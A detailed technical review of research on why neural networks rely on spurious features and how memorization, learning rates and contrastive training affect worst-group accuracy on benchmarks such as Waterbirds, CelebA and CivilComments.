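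Puli and colleagues prove that the spurious feature contributes more to the output than the core feature if the number of minority examples, $k$, is less than a tenth of the total, $n$, the spurious feature is large enough, and the number of dimensions is at least $C_1 k \log(3n)$ for some constant $C_1$. The model's accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. In the experiment, $k$ is about 100 and $k \log(3n)$ is about 800, so the theorem covers a model with 300 dimensions only if $C_1$ is below about 0.4. The failure in the experiment may therefore occur under milder conditions than the proof requires.

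A perfect core feature can give every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that, in this task, a linear classifier with equal margins must use the core feature alone if there are more examples than dimensions. They therefore designed losses that rise again once a margin passes a threshold, or that penalize large outputs directly. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of one of these losses, spectral decoupling, on three datasets. For the upper two rows, the team used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings. They used no group labels for the lower two.

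| Training and tuning | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, group labels for tuning | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Output penalty, group labels for tuning | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| ERM, no group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Output penalty, no group labels | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

Each figure is an average of two runs, and the ERM result of 72.8% has a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the gain in that comparison is uncertain. The gains on Waterbirds and CivilComments are much larger than the variation between runs. On the two image datasets, the output penalty does worse than regularized group DRO did in the 2019 experiments, though group DRO needs a group label for every training example.

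### Where the explanations disagree

In all four explanations, the failure comes from training rather than from a lack of information in the core feature. In all four, once the spurious feature is enough to classify the majority of training examples correctly, training puts little pressure on the model to use the core feature more. The explanations differ on what gives the spurious feature its advantage and whether more training would remove it.

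| Explanation | Must the spurious feature be simpler? | Would unlimited training remove the reliance? | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric skew | No | No | Require larger margins on the minority |
| Statistical skew | No | Yes, but very slowly | Oversample the minority or use weight decay |
| Simplicity bias | Yes | Unclear | Ensembles and adversarial training both failed |
| Gradient starvation | No, but it must be stronger | No | Penalize large outputs |
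| Cross-entropy margins | No, but it must be cheaper in norm | No | Penalize large or unequal margins |

The linear task of Puli and colleagues most clearly separates the margin explanation from simplicity bias. One straight boundary is enough for either feature, so simplicity in the sense of Shah and colleagues doesn't explain why the model relies more on the spurious one. Slow training isn't a sufficient explanation either, because under the conditions of the theorem the model relies on the spurious feature even in the limit of training. The result after 50,000 passes couldn't establish this alone, since a model still approaching the right solution might look the same.

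By contrast, the networks of Shah and colleagues had a small margin, although they could have kept the classes much further from the boundary by using the simple and banded features together. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that the two findings might be compatible because a network can have a large margin in its internal representation and a small one in the input, and the theory about margins concerns the internal representation. We therefore can't infer directly from results for linear models which input features a deep network will use.

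Gradient starvation and the margin explanation are harder to tell apart, because both support using a penalty on the outputs and can explain why it works. Puli and colleagues note that their linear task violates an assumption in the starvation theory, yet the penalty helps there too. This favors the equal-margin argument as an explanation of why the penalty works in that task. But the violated assumption shows only that the starvation proof doesn't apply. The influence of well-fitted examples still fades in the linear task, as it does generally under cross-entropy, so starvation could still play a role.

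These explanations probably describe parts of one process. Simplicity, scale and statistical skew can lead a model to learn the spurious feature early. Starvation, geometric skew and the preference for a small norm explain why later training doesn't correct its reliance on that feature. None of these experiments measures how much each part contributes on natural photographs.

### Does the optimizer matter?

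If the head start matters, a spurious feature should do harm only when it is easier to learn than the core feature. Murali, Puli and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) with images made of two halves. The bottom half was the core feature and the top half the spurious one, and the two always agreed in training. They measured difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers after which a network's implied answer for an image stops changing. After training, they blanked out the top half and measured accuracy on the bottom half.

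| Spurious half (mean depth) | Core half (mean depth) | Accuracy on the core half alone |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digit (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Photograph (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Photograph (6.8) | Digit (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Character marked with a white patch (1.1) | Digit (2.2) | 68.8% |

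The first two rows use the same clothing images and the same correlation strength. Replacing a hard spurious feature with an easy one was enough to lower accuracy to chance. The last result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. In the team's other experiments, which included medical images, signs of an easy spurious feature appeared in the early layers within two passes through the training data.

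How hard a feature is to learn also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues describe a task in which a white patch appears in one corner of even digits and another corner of odd ones. An ordinary network learns to use the patch's location, but a network designed to be insensitive to location can't.

Varying the learning rate is another test, because it changes the course of training but not the data or the loss. When Puli and colleagues tuned ERM on CelebA, worst-group accuracy differed by more than 20 points between combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The best model was trained with large values of both, stopped after 13 passes, and had a loss of about 0.4 on both the majority and the minority. With a smaller learning rate, the loss on the minority was clearly higher. The team thinks that large, unstable steps keep margins from growing, and so have an effect similar to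 that of their special losses. Weight decay can't be the whole cause, since in the 2019 experiments a strong penalty without group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) examined the effect more widely in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Most of their tasks have a core feature that always predicts the label and a simpler spurious feature that fails on 2.5% to 10% of the training data. They report that large learning rates consistently improved robustness across datasets, network designs and optimizers, and that the networks made more use of the core feature. They also argue that this effect partly explains why large learning rates work well on ordinary image benchmarks.

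Their account of the mechanism differs from that of Puli and colleagues in emphasizing the confident mistakes that networks trained with a large learning rate make on the exceptions. Under cross-entropy, an example that the network gets confidently wrong has close to the maximum influence on the next step, while well-fitted majority examples have almost none. This would counteract starvation, but it is less clear that such mistakes are compatible with the idea that large steps help by keeping all margins small and equal.

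Shah and colleagues had found no such benefit when they varied the learning rate and other settings on the data with a 95% reliable feature. None of the settings made the networks use the banded features. The results may differ because of how the simple feature fails. In their data, it is close to zero for the examples where it fails, so a network that relies on it would be unsure about them rather than confidently wrong. In a photo of a cow on sand, by contrast, the background clearly indicates "camel".

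## When does memorization itself cause the errors?

In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, networks often reached perfect training accuracy on minority groups but did consistently badly on new examples from those groups. Many papers blame memorization for such errors, but the word can mean memorizing the exceptions to a spurious correlation, such as individual cows on sand, or memorizing irrelevant features, such as the noise border around one photograph.

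One common measure of memorization compares two networks. Train one on the full training set $D$ and another on $D$ without example $i$, and take the difference between the probabilities they give to the correct label of that example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \hat{p}_{D}(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat{p}_{D \setminus i}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A photo of a typical cow on grass has a memorization score close to 0, because the network can classify it after training on other photos of cows on grass. A photo of a cow on sand has a score close to 1 if the network gets it right only after training on that photo.

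### Memorized exceptions

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that spurious correlations harm generalization when combined with memorization, but do not always do so alone. Their evidence comes from an artificial task in which each input has a core feature that follows the label and a spurious feature that agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. They scale the spurious feature so that ERM learns it faster. In one version, each input also has its own noise features.

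Without the noise features, the classifier first learned the spurious feature and classified the majority examples correctly. The minority examples still had a high loss, which the classifier could reduce only by putting more weight on the core feature. It then classified new examples from both groups correctly. With the noise features, training started the same way, but the classifier then fitted each minority example using that example's own noise. The training loss fell to zero, but the classifier failed on new minority examples.

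This extends the starvation argument, in which photographs of cows on grass soon stop helping the model learn shape. Only the photographs of cows on sand still push the model to rely on shape over background, and memorizing them removes their influence too.

Bayat and colleagues also prove a version of the result for linear models, in the limit of a very large training set. If the data contain noise features and a strong enough spurious feature, the classifier's predictions on new examples depend only on the spurious attribute. The spurious correlation has to hold in only 50.1% of the training examples, whereas the theorem in Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 paper required at least 2,000 in 2,001. But the strength of the spurious feature must be far greater than $\sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, where $d$ is the number of noise features, $\sigma_\epsilon$ is their standard deviation and $m$ is the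 number of majority examples.

The experiment is a proper intervention because the two versions of the task differ only in the noise. Nobody can repeat it on photographs, because every photograph has details of its own. The task's core feature also predicts the label reliably. When the core feature is noisy, using the spurious feature can lower ERM's training loss even if the model can't memorize anything.

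### Memorization-aware training

Memorization-aware training (MAT), the remedy Bayat and colleagues propose, requires a prediction for each training example from a network that was not trained on it. An earlier method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), provides these held-out predictions. It randomly splits the data in half, trains one network on each half while encouraging both to rely on spurious features, and uses each network to classify the other half.

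MAT then converts each held-out prediction into the probability of each true label given that prediction. Suppose that half of the photographs show cows, 90% of the animals stand on their usual ground, and the held-out network goes by the ground alone. It answers "camel" for a cow on sand. Of all the photographs that get this answer, 10% show cows, so the converted probabilities $p^{\text{ho}}$ are 0.1 for "cow" and 0.9 for "camel". MAT adds their logarithms to the network's logits $f(x_i)$, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities:

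$$L_{\text{MAT}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\Big(\text{softmax}\big(f(x_i) + \log p^{\text{ho}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big),\; y_i\Big)$$

At the start of training the logits are roughly equal, so the shifted probability of the correct label is 0.1 for a cow on sand and 0.9 for a cow on grass. An example's influence on the next step is proportional to 1 minus this probability, so the cow on sand has nine times the influence of the cow on grass. Animals on their usual ground are nine times as common, so the majority and the minority have equal total influence. Their effects on the background weight cancel, and the first step doesn't change it. Under ERM, with two features of equal strength, the background weight would grow 80% as fast as the core weight.

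The table gives worst-group accuracies. Bayat and colleagues ran group DRO, ERM and MAT themselves and took the figures for XRM with group DRO from the earlier XRM paper. In that combination, XRM uses the held-out predictions to guess the groups, and group DRO then trains on the guessed groups.

| Training and tuning | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, group labels for training and tuning | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |
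| ERM, group labels for tuning | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| MAT, group labels for tuning | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| ERM, no group labels | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| XRM with group DRO, no group labels | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| MAT, no group labels | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |

MAT clearly beats ERM on the two image datasets and does about as well as group DRO with full labels. Its average accuracy is lower than ERM's, at 90.4% compared with 97.3% on Waterbirds when both methods had group labels for tuning. Logit correction and automatic feature reweighting did slightly better than MAT on the worst group in Waterbirds, at 90.5% and 90.4%, according to their original papers.

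Much of MAT's gain probably comes from finding the minority examples, since XRM with group DRO uses the same kind of held-out predictions. It scores almost the same as MAT on three of the four datasets and four points higher on CivilComments.

MAT would also probably stop helping if training continued indefinitely. Bayat and colleagues show in a small logistic regression that reweighting eventually reaches the same solution as ERM, while shifting the logits does not. But the shift in that demonstration grows with the norm of the model's weights, whereas the shift in MAT is fixed. In a linear model, growing margins would therefore eventually make MAT's shift negligible, just as they do with a weight of 60 on a minority example. In the benchmark experiments, Bayat and colleagues stopped training at the point where worst-group validation accuracy was highest.

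They also estimated memorization scores on Waterbirds, using an approximation because retraining a network once per image would take too much computation. With ERM, minority images had higher scores than majority images. With MAT, the scores were lower overall and similar across groups. These results fit the claim that less memorization leads to better generalization, but they fit the reverse equally well, because a network that has learned to recognize birds can fit the training images with less memorization.

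### Choosing training data by how hard it is to fit

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, use a memorization score to decide which training examples to keep, then run ordinary ERM on those. They use each example's average loss over training in place of the exact score, because earlier work showed that accumulated loss bounds the memorization score.

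A single score of this kind mostly reflects the background, so they train two networks and compute one score from each. The first network is meant to learn only the spurious feature. After every pass through the data, each example gets the weight

$$\lambda_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\ell_i}{\operatorname{median}_j \ell_j}\right),$$

so an example with the median loss has a weight of about 0.37, while one with ten times that loss has almost none. The network therefore concentrates on the examples that the spurious feature makes easy. The second network trains with the logarithm of the first network's output added to its logits, as in MAT, which pushes it toward the core feature.

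The method keeps examples that were hard for the first network, since these are probably exceptions to the correlation. It fills the remaining places with other examples, chosen by how hard they were for the second network. "Memorization-guided" here means that the method keeps the examples a network is most likely to memorize. Most of the examples it discards are from the majority. On Waterbirds, a selection of 10% contains about 480 images, enough for all of the roughly 240 minority images and an equal number from the majority.

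The table compares worst-group accuracy after training on all the data with accuracy after training on 10% of it, selected in one of three ways. Unlike Fazla and Hashemi's method, random selection with equal group sizes requires group labels.

| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Random 10%, equal groups | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Colored digits | 56.6% | 1.8% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
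| MetaShift (photographs) | 73.2% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

Average accuracy fell by about five points on Waterbirds and two on MetaShift, and rose on the other two datasets. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, the selected images do about as well as a random selection with equal groups, so balance alone could explain the gain. This agrees with the earlier finding that subsampling works because it leaves fewer majority examples to fit. On the colored digits and MetaShift, the selected images do better than the random balanced selection, which suggests that choosing by the difficulty of the core feature also helps. But the random balanced result on the colored digits has a standard deviation of almost 14 points, so the size of the advantage there is uncertain.

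### Memorized irrelevant features

Bombari and Mondelli also derived how strongly a model associates a noise border with a label. They write an input as $z = [x, y]$, where $x$ is the picture and $y$ the irrelevant part, and call the label $g$. After training, they replace the picture $x_1$ of a training example with an unrelated one, or with blank pixels, and keep $y_1$. The covariance between the model's output and the label $g_1$ then measures how strongly the model has memorized the link between $y_1$ and $g_1$.

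Their theory covers models that are linear in their parameters and fit the training data perfectly. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained parameters, $\theta^*_{-1}$ the parameters after training without example 1, and $z_1^s$ the altered input. The output on the altered input is then approximately

$$f(z_1^s, \theta^*) = f(z_1^s, \theta^*_{-1}) + \gamma\,\big(g_1 - f(z_1, \theta^*_{-1})\big).$$

The first term on the right comes from a model that never trained on example 1, so it contains no information about $g_1$. The expression in parentheses is this model's error on the original example. Fitting the example corrects that error, and a fraction $\gamma$ of the correction carries over to any other picture with the same border.

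The fraction $\gamma$ is the feature alignment between the altered and the original input. It measures how similar the two are in the model's feature space, after removing everything that the other training examples already account for. Two identical inputs have an alignment of 1. From the equation, Bombari and Mondelli derive the bound

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(z_1^s, \theta^*),\, g_1\big) \;\leq\; \gamma\, \sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\, \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(g_1)},$$

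where $\mathcal{R}$ is the generalization error, the mean squared error on new data. Suppose that the labels are 1 and −1 in equal numbers, so their variance is 1, and that $\gamma$ is 0.25. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.36, the covariance can be at most 0.15, and if $\mathcal{R}$ falls to 0.04, at most 0.05. In this theory, poor generalization causes the memorization, because a model that already predicts an example well has little left to correct.

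The alignment also depends on the activation function. For a linearized two-layer network, called the neural tangent kernel model, Bombari and Mondelli obtain

$$\gamma = \alpha\, \frac{\sum_{l \geq 1} \mu_l^2\, \alpha^l}{\sum_{l \geq 1} \mu_l^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the irrelevant part's share of the input, and $\mu_l$ is the size of the order-$l$ component in the polynomial expansion of the activation function's derivative. If the input has an irrelevant part and the activation is nonlinear, $\gamma$ is positive, so some memorization is possible whenever the model generalizes imperfectly.

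They tested this model on the MNIST digits 1 and 7 and on the cats and ships of CIFAR-10. They used two activation functions. The only varying component of the first function's derivative was of order 1, which gives $\gamma = \alpha^2$. For the second, it was of order 7, which gives $\gamma = \alpha^8$. A 10-pixel border around a digit makes up about 66% of the input, so the formula predicts an alignment of 0.44 for the first function and 0.04 for the second. An 8-pixel border around a CIFAR-10 image makes up about 56%, so the predictions are 0.31 and 0.01.

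On both datasets, the network with the higher-order activation was indeed worse at recovering the label from the border alone. More training examples raised accuracy on new images and lowered accuracy at recovering the label from the border. More data had the same effect on ordinary fully connected and convolutional networks, including ResNets, although the theorems don't cover these networks.

This memorization can cause errors when an old border reappears. It can also reveal private information, since someone who has only the irrelevant part of a training example may be able to recover its label.

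### How few examples are enough?

Some spurious features accompany a label in a few training examples, so they are rarer than the grass that appears behind hundreds of cows but more common than the border that appears once. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) describes a face classifier whose training set contained a picture of Tony Blair in front of a pink background. The classifier then gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to every image with a pink background.

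To find out how many examples this takes, they added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion (a dataset of clothing images). The pattern was either a small shape or random noise across the image. They then added the same pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of the chosen class by more than 0.1.

With the strongest noise pattern, only one to three marked examples in a training set of 50,000 or 60,000 images were enough to increase that share significantly. Patterns spread over the image were generally easier to learn than small ones. Randomly shifting the CIFAR-10 images during training did not prevent the effect.

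A test with natural photographs gave similar but weaker results. Yang and colleagues used NICO++, whose images show 60 kinds of objects in six contexts, such as autumn or water. They removed one context from the training data, put back a few images of a single kind of object in that context, and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50. In five of nine trials, ten such images were enough to make the network mistake other objects in that context for the chosen kind significantly more often.

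An ordinary test would not reveal the problem, because accuracy on unmarked test images stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST and between 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10, however many marked examples the training set contained. Yang and colleagues also added the pattern to test images of the other classes. Some patterns reduced accuracy even in networks that had never trained on them, so only the additional drop in networks trained on marked examples is due to the learned association. That additional drop began at about 10 to 100 marked training examples.

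As with the hummingbird feeders in ImageNet, no training example contradicts the association, so group DRO and reweighting have no minority group to upweight. Weight decay and adding random noise to the inputs both reduced reliance on the pattern with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but neither eliminated it. Clipping the gradients to limit the size of each training step didn't help without lowering accuracy, and two methods for deleting the influence of chosen examples after training were ineffective.

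Yang and colleagues found that larger networks did not always learn the rare patterns more easily, and they present this as contrary to the 2020 paper by Sagawa and colleagues. The two results conflict less than that suggests, because larger size did harm in the 2020 paper when networks were trained with reweighting, which Yang and colleagues did not use.

### Is memorization the cause?

Memorization fairly clearly causes the errors when the pattern is rare. Yang and colleagues compared networks trained with and without a few examples carrying the pattern, and only the networks trained with them made the additional errors. For a widespread feature such as grass, a network that has memorized few of the exceptions can still do extremely badly on the minority, as the early-stopped ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues did on Waterbirds. If memorization caused the reliance on grass, such a network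 should do well on the minority.

A theorem of Fazla and Hashemi describes how this can happen. If a share $\alpha$ of the examples belongs to the majority, and the spurious and core features have strengths $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$, they assume that

$$\beta^s (2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

In a simplified model of a network, if the spurious feature is strong enough relative to the core feature, the expected margin is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example for a period at the start of training. The network therefore leans toward the wrong label on every minority example before it has had time to memorize any of them. With a majority share of 95%, this requires the spurious feature to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature.

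Preventing memorization is also no cure by itself, since the strong penalty in the 2019 experiments lowered the worst-group accuracy of ERM.

Memorization can, however, keep a network relying on spurious features, as the artificial task with and without noise features shows. It is less certain how much of this reliance would disappear without memorization. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks on artificial data with true-or-false features. The networks kept large weights on a strongly correlated spurious feature even after they had confidently learned the core feature. Retraining on more balanced data reduced those weights.

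Memorization is not always harmful. Bayat and colleagues trained regression models on targets with added noise, so that no model could fit them perfectly using the core feature alone. When the example-specific features were weak, the model learned the true relation and used those features to memorize the remaining noise, which did little harm on new data. When they were stronger, it learned the relation only partially. Without them, it distorted the relation to fit the noisy targets and generalized very badly. Removing the features a model uses to memorize can therefore worsen generalization when some training targets are wrong.

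In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for the memorized exceptions inside a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. They ranked the network's channels, the units that each detect one pattern across the image, by the size of their weights or gradients, and zeroed up to three of the top channels. This changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups and by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups. Replacing the channels' weights with small random values had similar effects. Minority test accuracy stayed relatively stable, which suggests that these channels stored details useful only for the training images.

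The accuracies before the intervention limit how many of the errors memorization can explain.

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

The network got 64% of new landbirds on water wrong, but it also got 52% of those in its training set wrong, and it can't have memorized the correct labels of the ones it got wrong. Only the remaining gap of about 12 points could reflect memorized answers that failed to carry over to new birds. Test accuracy hardly changed when You and colleagues disabled the channels, so the stored details do not seem to have caused the errors on new birds directly. If they did harm, they did it during training, by lowering the loss on birds the network had not learned to recognize.

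## What did Zhang et al. find in the network's representations?

A network's representation of an input is the vector it computes just before its final classification layer. If waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water have very different representations, the final layer can easily classify one group correctly and the other wrongly. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang and colleagues measured how far apart the representations of such groups are as a spurious correlation gets stronger. They then designed a training method, also called Correct-N-Contrast, to bring these representations closer together.

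For their measurements, Zhang et al. colored the handwritten digits of MNIST and sorted them into five classes of two digits each (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on), with one color assigned to each class. A chosen share of the training images had the color of their class, while the test images had random colors. When the share was 20%, the level expected by chance, a small network trained with ERM grouped its representations by digit. At 95%, it grouped them largely by color, although its only task was to predict the digit.

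In the version Zhang et al. used to compare methods, 99.5% of training images have the color that matches their class. ERM's accuracy was 20.1% on average and 0.0% in the worst group. A classifier that used only color would average 20%, because a random color matches the class one time in five. The training set contains about 240 exceptions, spread over 20 combinations of class and wrong color, so a typical minority group has about a dozen images.

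Zhang and colleagues used two measures. The alignment loss is the average distance between the representations of images that share a label but differ in the spurious attribute. If $G$ and $G'$ are two such groups of images and $f_{\text{enc}}(x)$ is the representation of image $x$, it is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(G, G') = \frac{1}{|G|\,|G'|} \sum_{x \in G} \sum_{x' \in G'} \lVert f_{\text{enc}}(x) - f_{\text{enc}}(x') \rVert_2 .$$

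A low alignment loss means the two groups lie close together. The loss would not be zero even in a network that ignored the background, because a pelican and a mallard also differ.

The other measure is mutual information, which is how much the representation $z$ reduces our uncertainty about something else, such as the class $y$. The team estimated it by fitting a logistic regression that predicts $y$ from $z$ and computing

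$$\hat{I}(Y; Z) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{z \in Z} \sum_{y} p(y \mid z) \log \frac{p(y \mid z)}{p(y)} .$$

They did the same for the spurious attribute. The estimate is zero if the regression learns nothing from the representation. For an attribute with two equally common values, it is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so the estimate can miss information that only a more complex classifier could extract.

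As the color correlation grew stronger, the alignment loss and the representations' information about color rose, while worst-group accuracy and the information about the digit fell. Accuracy was especially low when the representations held more information about color than about the digit. However, the stronger correlation could have caused all of these changes, so the experiment does not establish that poor alignment causes the errors. A follow-up paper, *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022), also links low worst-group accuracy to groups that lie far apart in the representations of large pretrained networks.

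### A bound on the worst group

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem that connects alignment to worst-group loss. For a class $y$, let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(y)$ be the loss in its worst group, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(y)$ its average loss, and $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(y)$ the largest alignment loss between any two of its groups. Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

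$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(y) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}}(y) \;\leq\; B\, C_1\, \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{align}}(y) \;+\; \max_{g}\; C_2 \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln(k/\delta)}{n_g}} .$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups in the class, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and $C_2$ is the largest possible loss. The constant $B$ limits how much the final layer can magnify a difference between two representations, and $C_1$ limits how fast the loss can change with the layer's output. If the representations of two images are a distance $d$ apart, their losses therefore differ by at most $B C_1 d$. Averaging this over all pairs of images from two groups gives the first term. The second term allows for the chance that the training examples don't represent their group well.

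For small groups, the second term is so large that the theorem guarantees very little. Waterbirds has two groups per class and only 56 waterbirds on land. At 95% confidence, the term is then

$$C_2 \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln(2/0.05)}{56}} \approx 0.73\, C_2,$$

so even with an alignment loss of zero, the gap could be as large as 73% of the maximum loss. For CelebA, whose smallest group has 1,387 images, the figure is about 15%. (These calculations are not in the paper.) Some of this is due to loose constants. The usual form of Hoeffding's inequality, on which the proof relies, would give about 24% for Waterbirds and 5% for CelebA.

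A more serious problem is that the proof treats the network as fixed before the training examples were drawn. A network trained on those examples can have a low loss on them and a high loss on new ones, as ERM networks do on the minority groups of Waterbirds. The argument does hold for images not used in training, and the team computed its alignment and information measures on test images.

A low alignment loss also doesn't guarantee a good classifier. A network that gave every image the same representation would have an alignment loss of zero and no gap between groups, but it couldn't tell the classes apart. We can't always compare alignment losses between networks either, because halving every representation and doubling the final layer's weights would halve the alignment loss without changing any prediction. The theorem accounts for this rescaling through $B$.

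### Pulling groups together

Correct-N-Contrast uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to some pairs of inputs and dissimilar ones to others. It estimates the spurious attributes of the training examples with an ERM network:

1. Train a network with ERM, using a strong penalty on the weights or only a few passes through the data.
2. Record its prediction for each training example, and treat this prediction as a stand-in for the spurious attribute.
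3. Start a new network. Choose an example as the "anchor", then sample "positives" with the same label but a different prediction, and "negatives" with a different label but the same prediction.
4. Update the new network so that the anchor's representation moves toward the positives and away from the negatives, while the network also learns to classify all of these examples.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other anchors.

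The regularization in step 1 is essential because an ERM network that had memorized every label would predict "waterbird" for every waterbird, so no example could have the same label as the anchor but a different prediction.

Suppose the anchor is a pelican over the ocean, which the ERM network correctly labels "waterbird". As positives, the method samples 17 waterbirds that the ERM network labeled "landbird", most of which should be on land. As negatives, it samples 17 landbirds that the ERM network labeled "waterbird", most of which should be over water. A typical positive therefore has a different background from the pelican, and a typical negative has the same one, so the background doesn't help the network represent the pelican as more similar to the positives than to the negatives.

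The method then swaps the roles, so one of the waterbirds on land becomes the anchor, the pelican and 16 other correctly classified waterbirds become its positives, and 17 landbirds that the ERM network labeled "landbird" become its negatives. If the ERM network's predictions match the backgrounds, the batch of 68 images contains 17 from each of the four groups.

For an anchor with representation $z$, positives $z_m^+$ and negatives $z_n^-$, all scaled to length 1, the contrastive loss is

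$$-\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln \frac{\exp(z \cdot z_m^+ / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp(z \cdot z_j^+ / \tau) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \exp(z \cdot z_n^- / \tau)} .$$

The dot product $z \cdot z_m^+$ is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. The temperature $\tau$, a constant set to 0.1 on Waterbirds, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. If the pelican has a similarity of 0.5 to every waterbird on land and 0.8 to every landbird on water, its loss is about 5.9. If the two similarities were exchanged, the loss would be about 2.9, close to the minimum of $\ln 17 \approx 2.8$. The total loss on Waterbirds weights this term by 0.75 and the ordinary classification loss by 0.25.

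For the predictions in step 2, the team clustered the ERM network's representations instead of using its outputs. They made as many clusters as there are classes and gave each cluster one label, choosing the assignment that matched the most training labels. On Waterbirds, these clusters seemed to follow the backgrounds more closely than the outputs did.

Zhang and colleagues report that the ERM network predicted the spurious attribute with 94.7% accuracy on Waterbirds, where it is the background, and 84.0% on CelebA, where it is gender. The Waterbirds figure is weak evidence that the network had learned the background, because the kind of bird matches the background in 95% of the training images. A network that recognized every bird and ignored the background would score about as well. The CelebA figure is more informative because most of the women in that dataset are not blond, so hair color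 alone would predict gender much less accurately.

### Comparison with Just Train Twice

The main competing method, from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), is simpler. It also starts with a regularized ERM network, but it collects the training examples that this network misclassifies, called the error set. It then trains a second network with ERM on data in which each example from the error set appears 100 times for Waterbirds and 50 times for CelebA.

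On Waterbirds, the error set included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). But these made up only 19.1% of the error set, and the group frequencies that Liu and colleagues report imply that about half of it was waterbirds on water. The spurious correlation holds for those images, but waterbirds are the rarer class, and the ERM network makes more mistakes on waterbirds on water than on landbirds on land. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. The method therefore seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups, and it matters little which images it repeats.

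The next table gives the worst-group accuracy that Zhang and colleagues reported, with average accuracy in parentheses. Of the four methods, only group DRO uses group labels for the training data.

| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | Correct-N-Contrast | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 0.0% (20.1%) | 74.5% (90.2%) | 77.4% (90.9%) | 78.5% (90.6%) |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% (97.3%) | 83.8% (89.3%) | 88.5% (90.9%) | 89.9% (92.0%) |
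| CelebA | 47.7% (94.9%) | 81.5% (88.1%) | 88.8% (89.9%) | 88.9% (93.9%) |
| CivilComments | 58.6% (92.1%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 68.9% (81.7%) | 69.8% (89.0%) |

Correct-N-Contrast comes within 1.4 points of group DRO on every dataset. Except on the digits, its average accuracy is lower than ERM's, by about 6 points on Waterbirds, 5 on CelebA and 10 on CivilComments. On CivilComments, Just Train Twice does slightly better in the worst group and loses only one point of average accuracy, so there is little reason to prefer Correct-N-Contrast there.

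CivilComments is also an unusual test of robustness to spurious features. The spurious attribute is whether an online comment mentions any of eight demographic identities, such as "female" or "Muslim". Each identity has one group of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments, making 16 overlapping groups. In Liu and colleagues' error set, toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned. This suggests that the ERM network struggled with the rarer label in general. Liu and colleagues also note that balancing the two labels alone achieves about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO.

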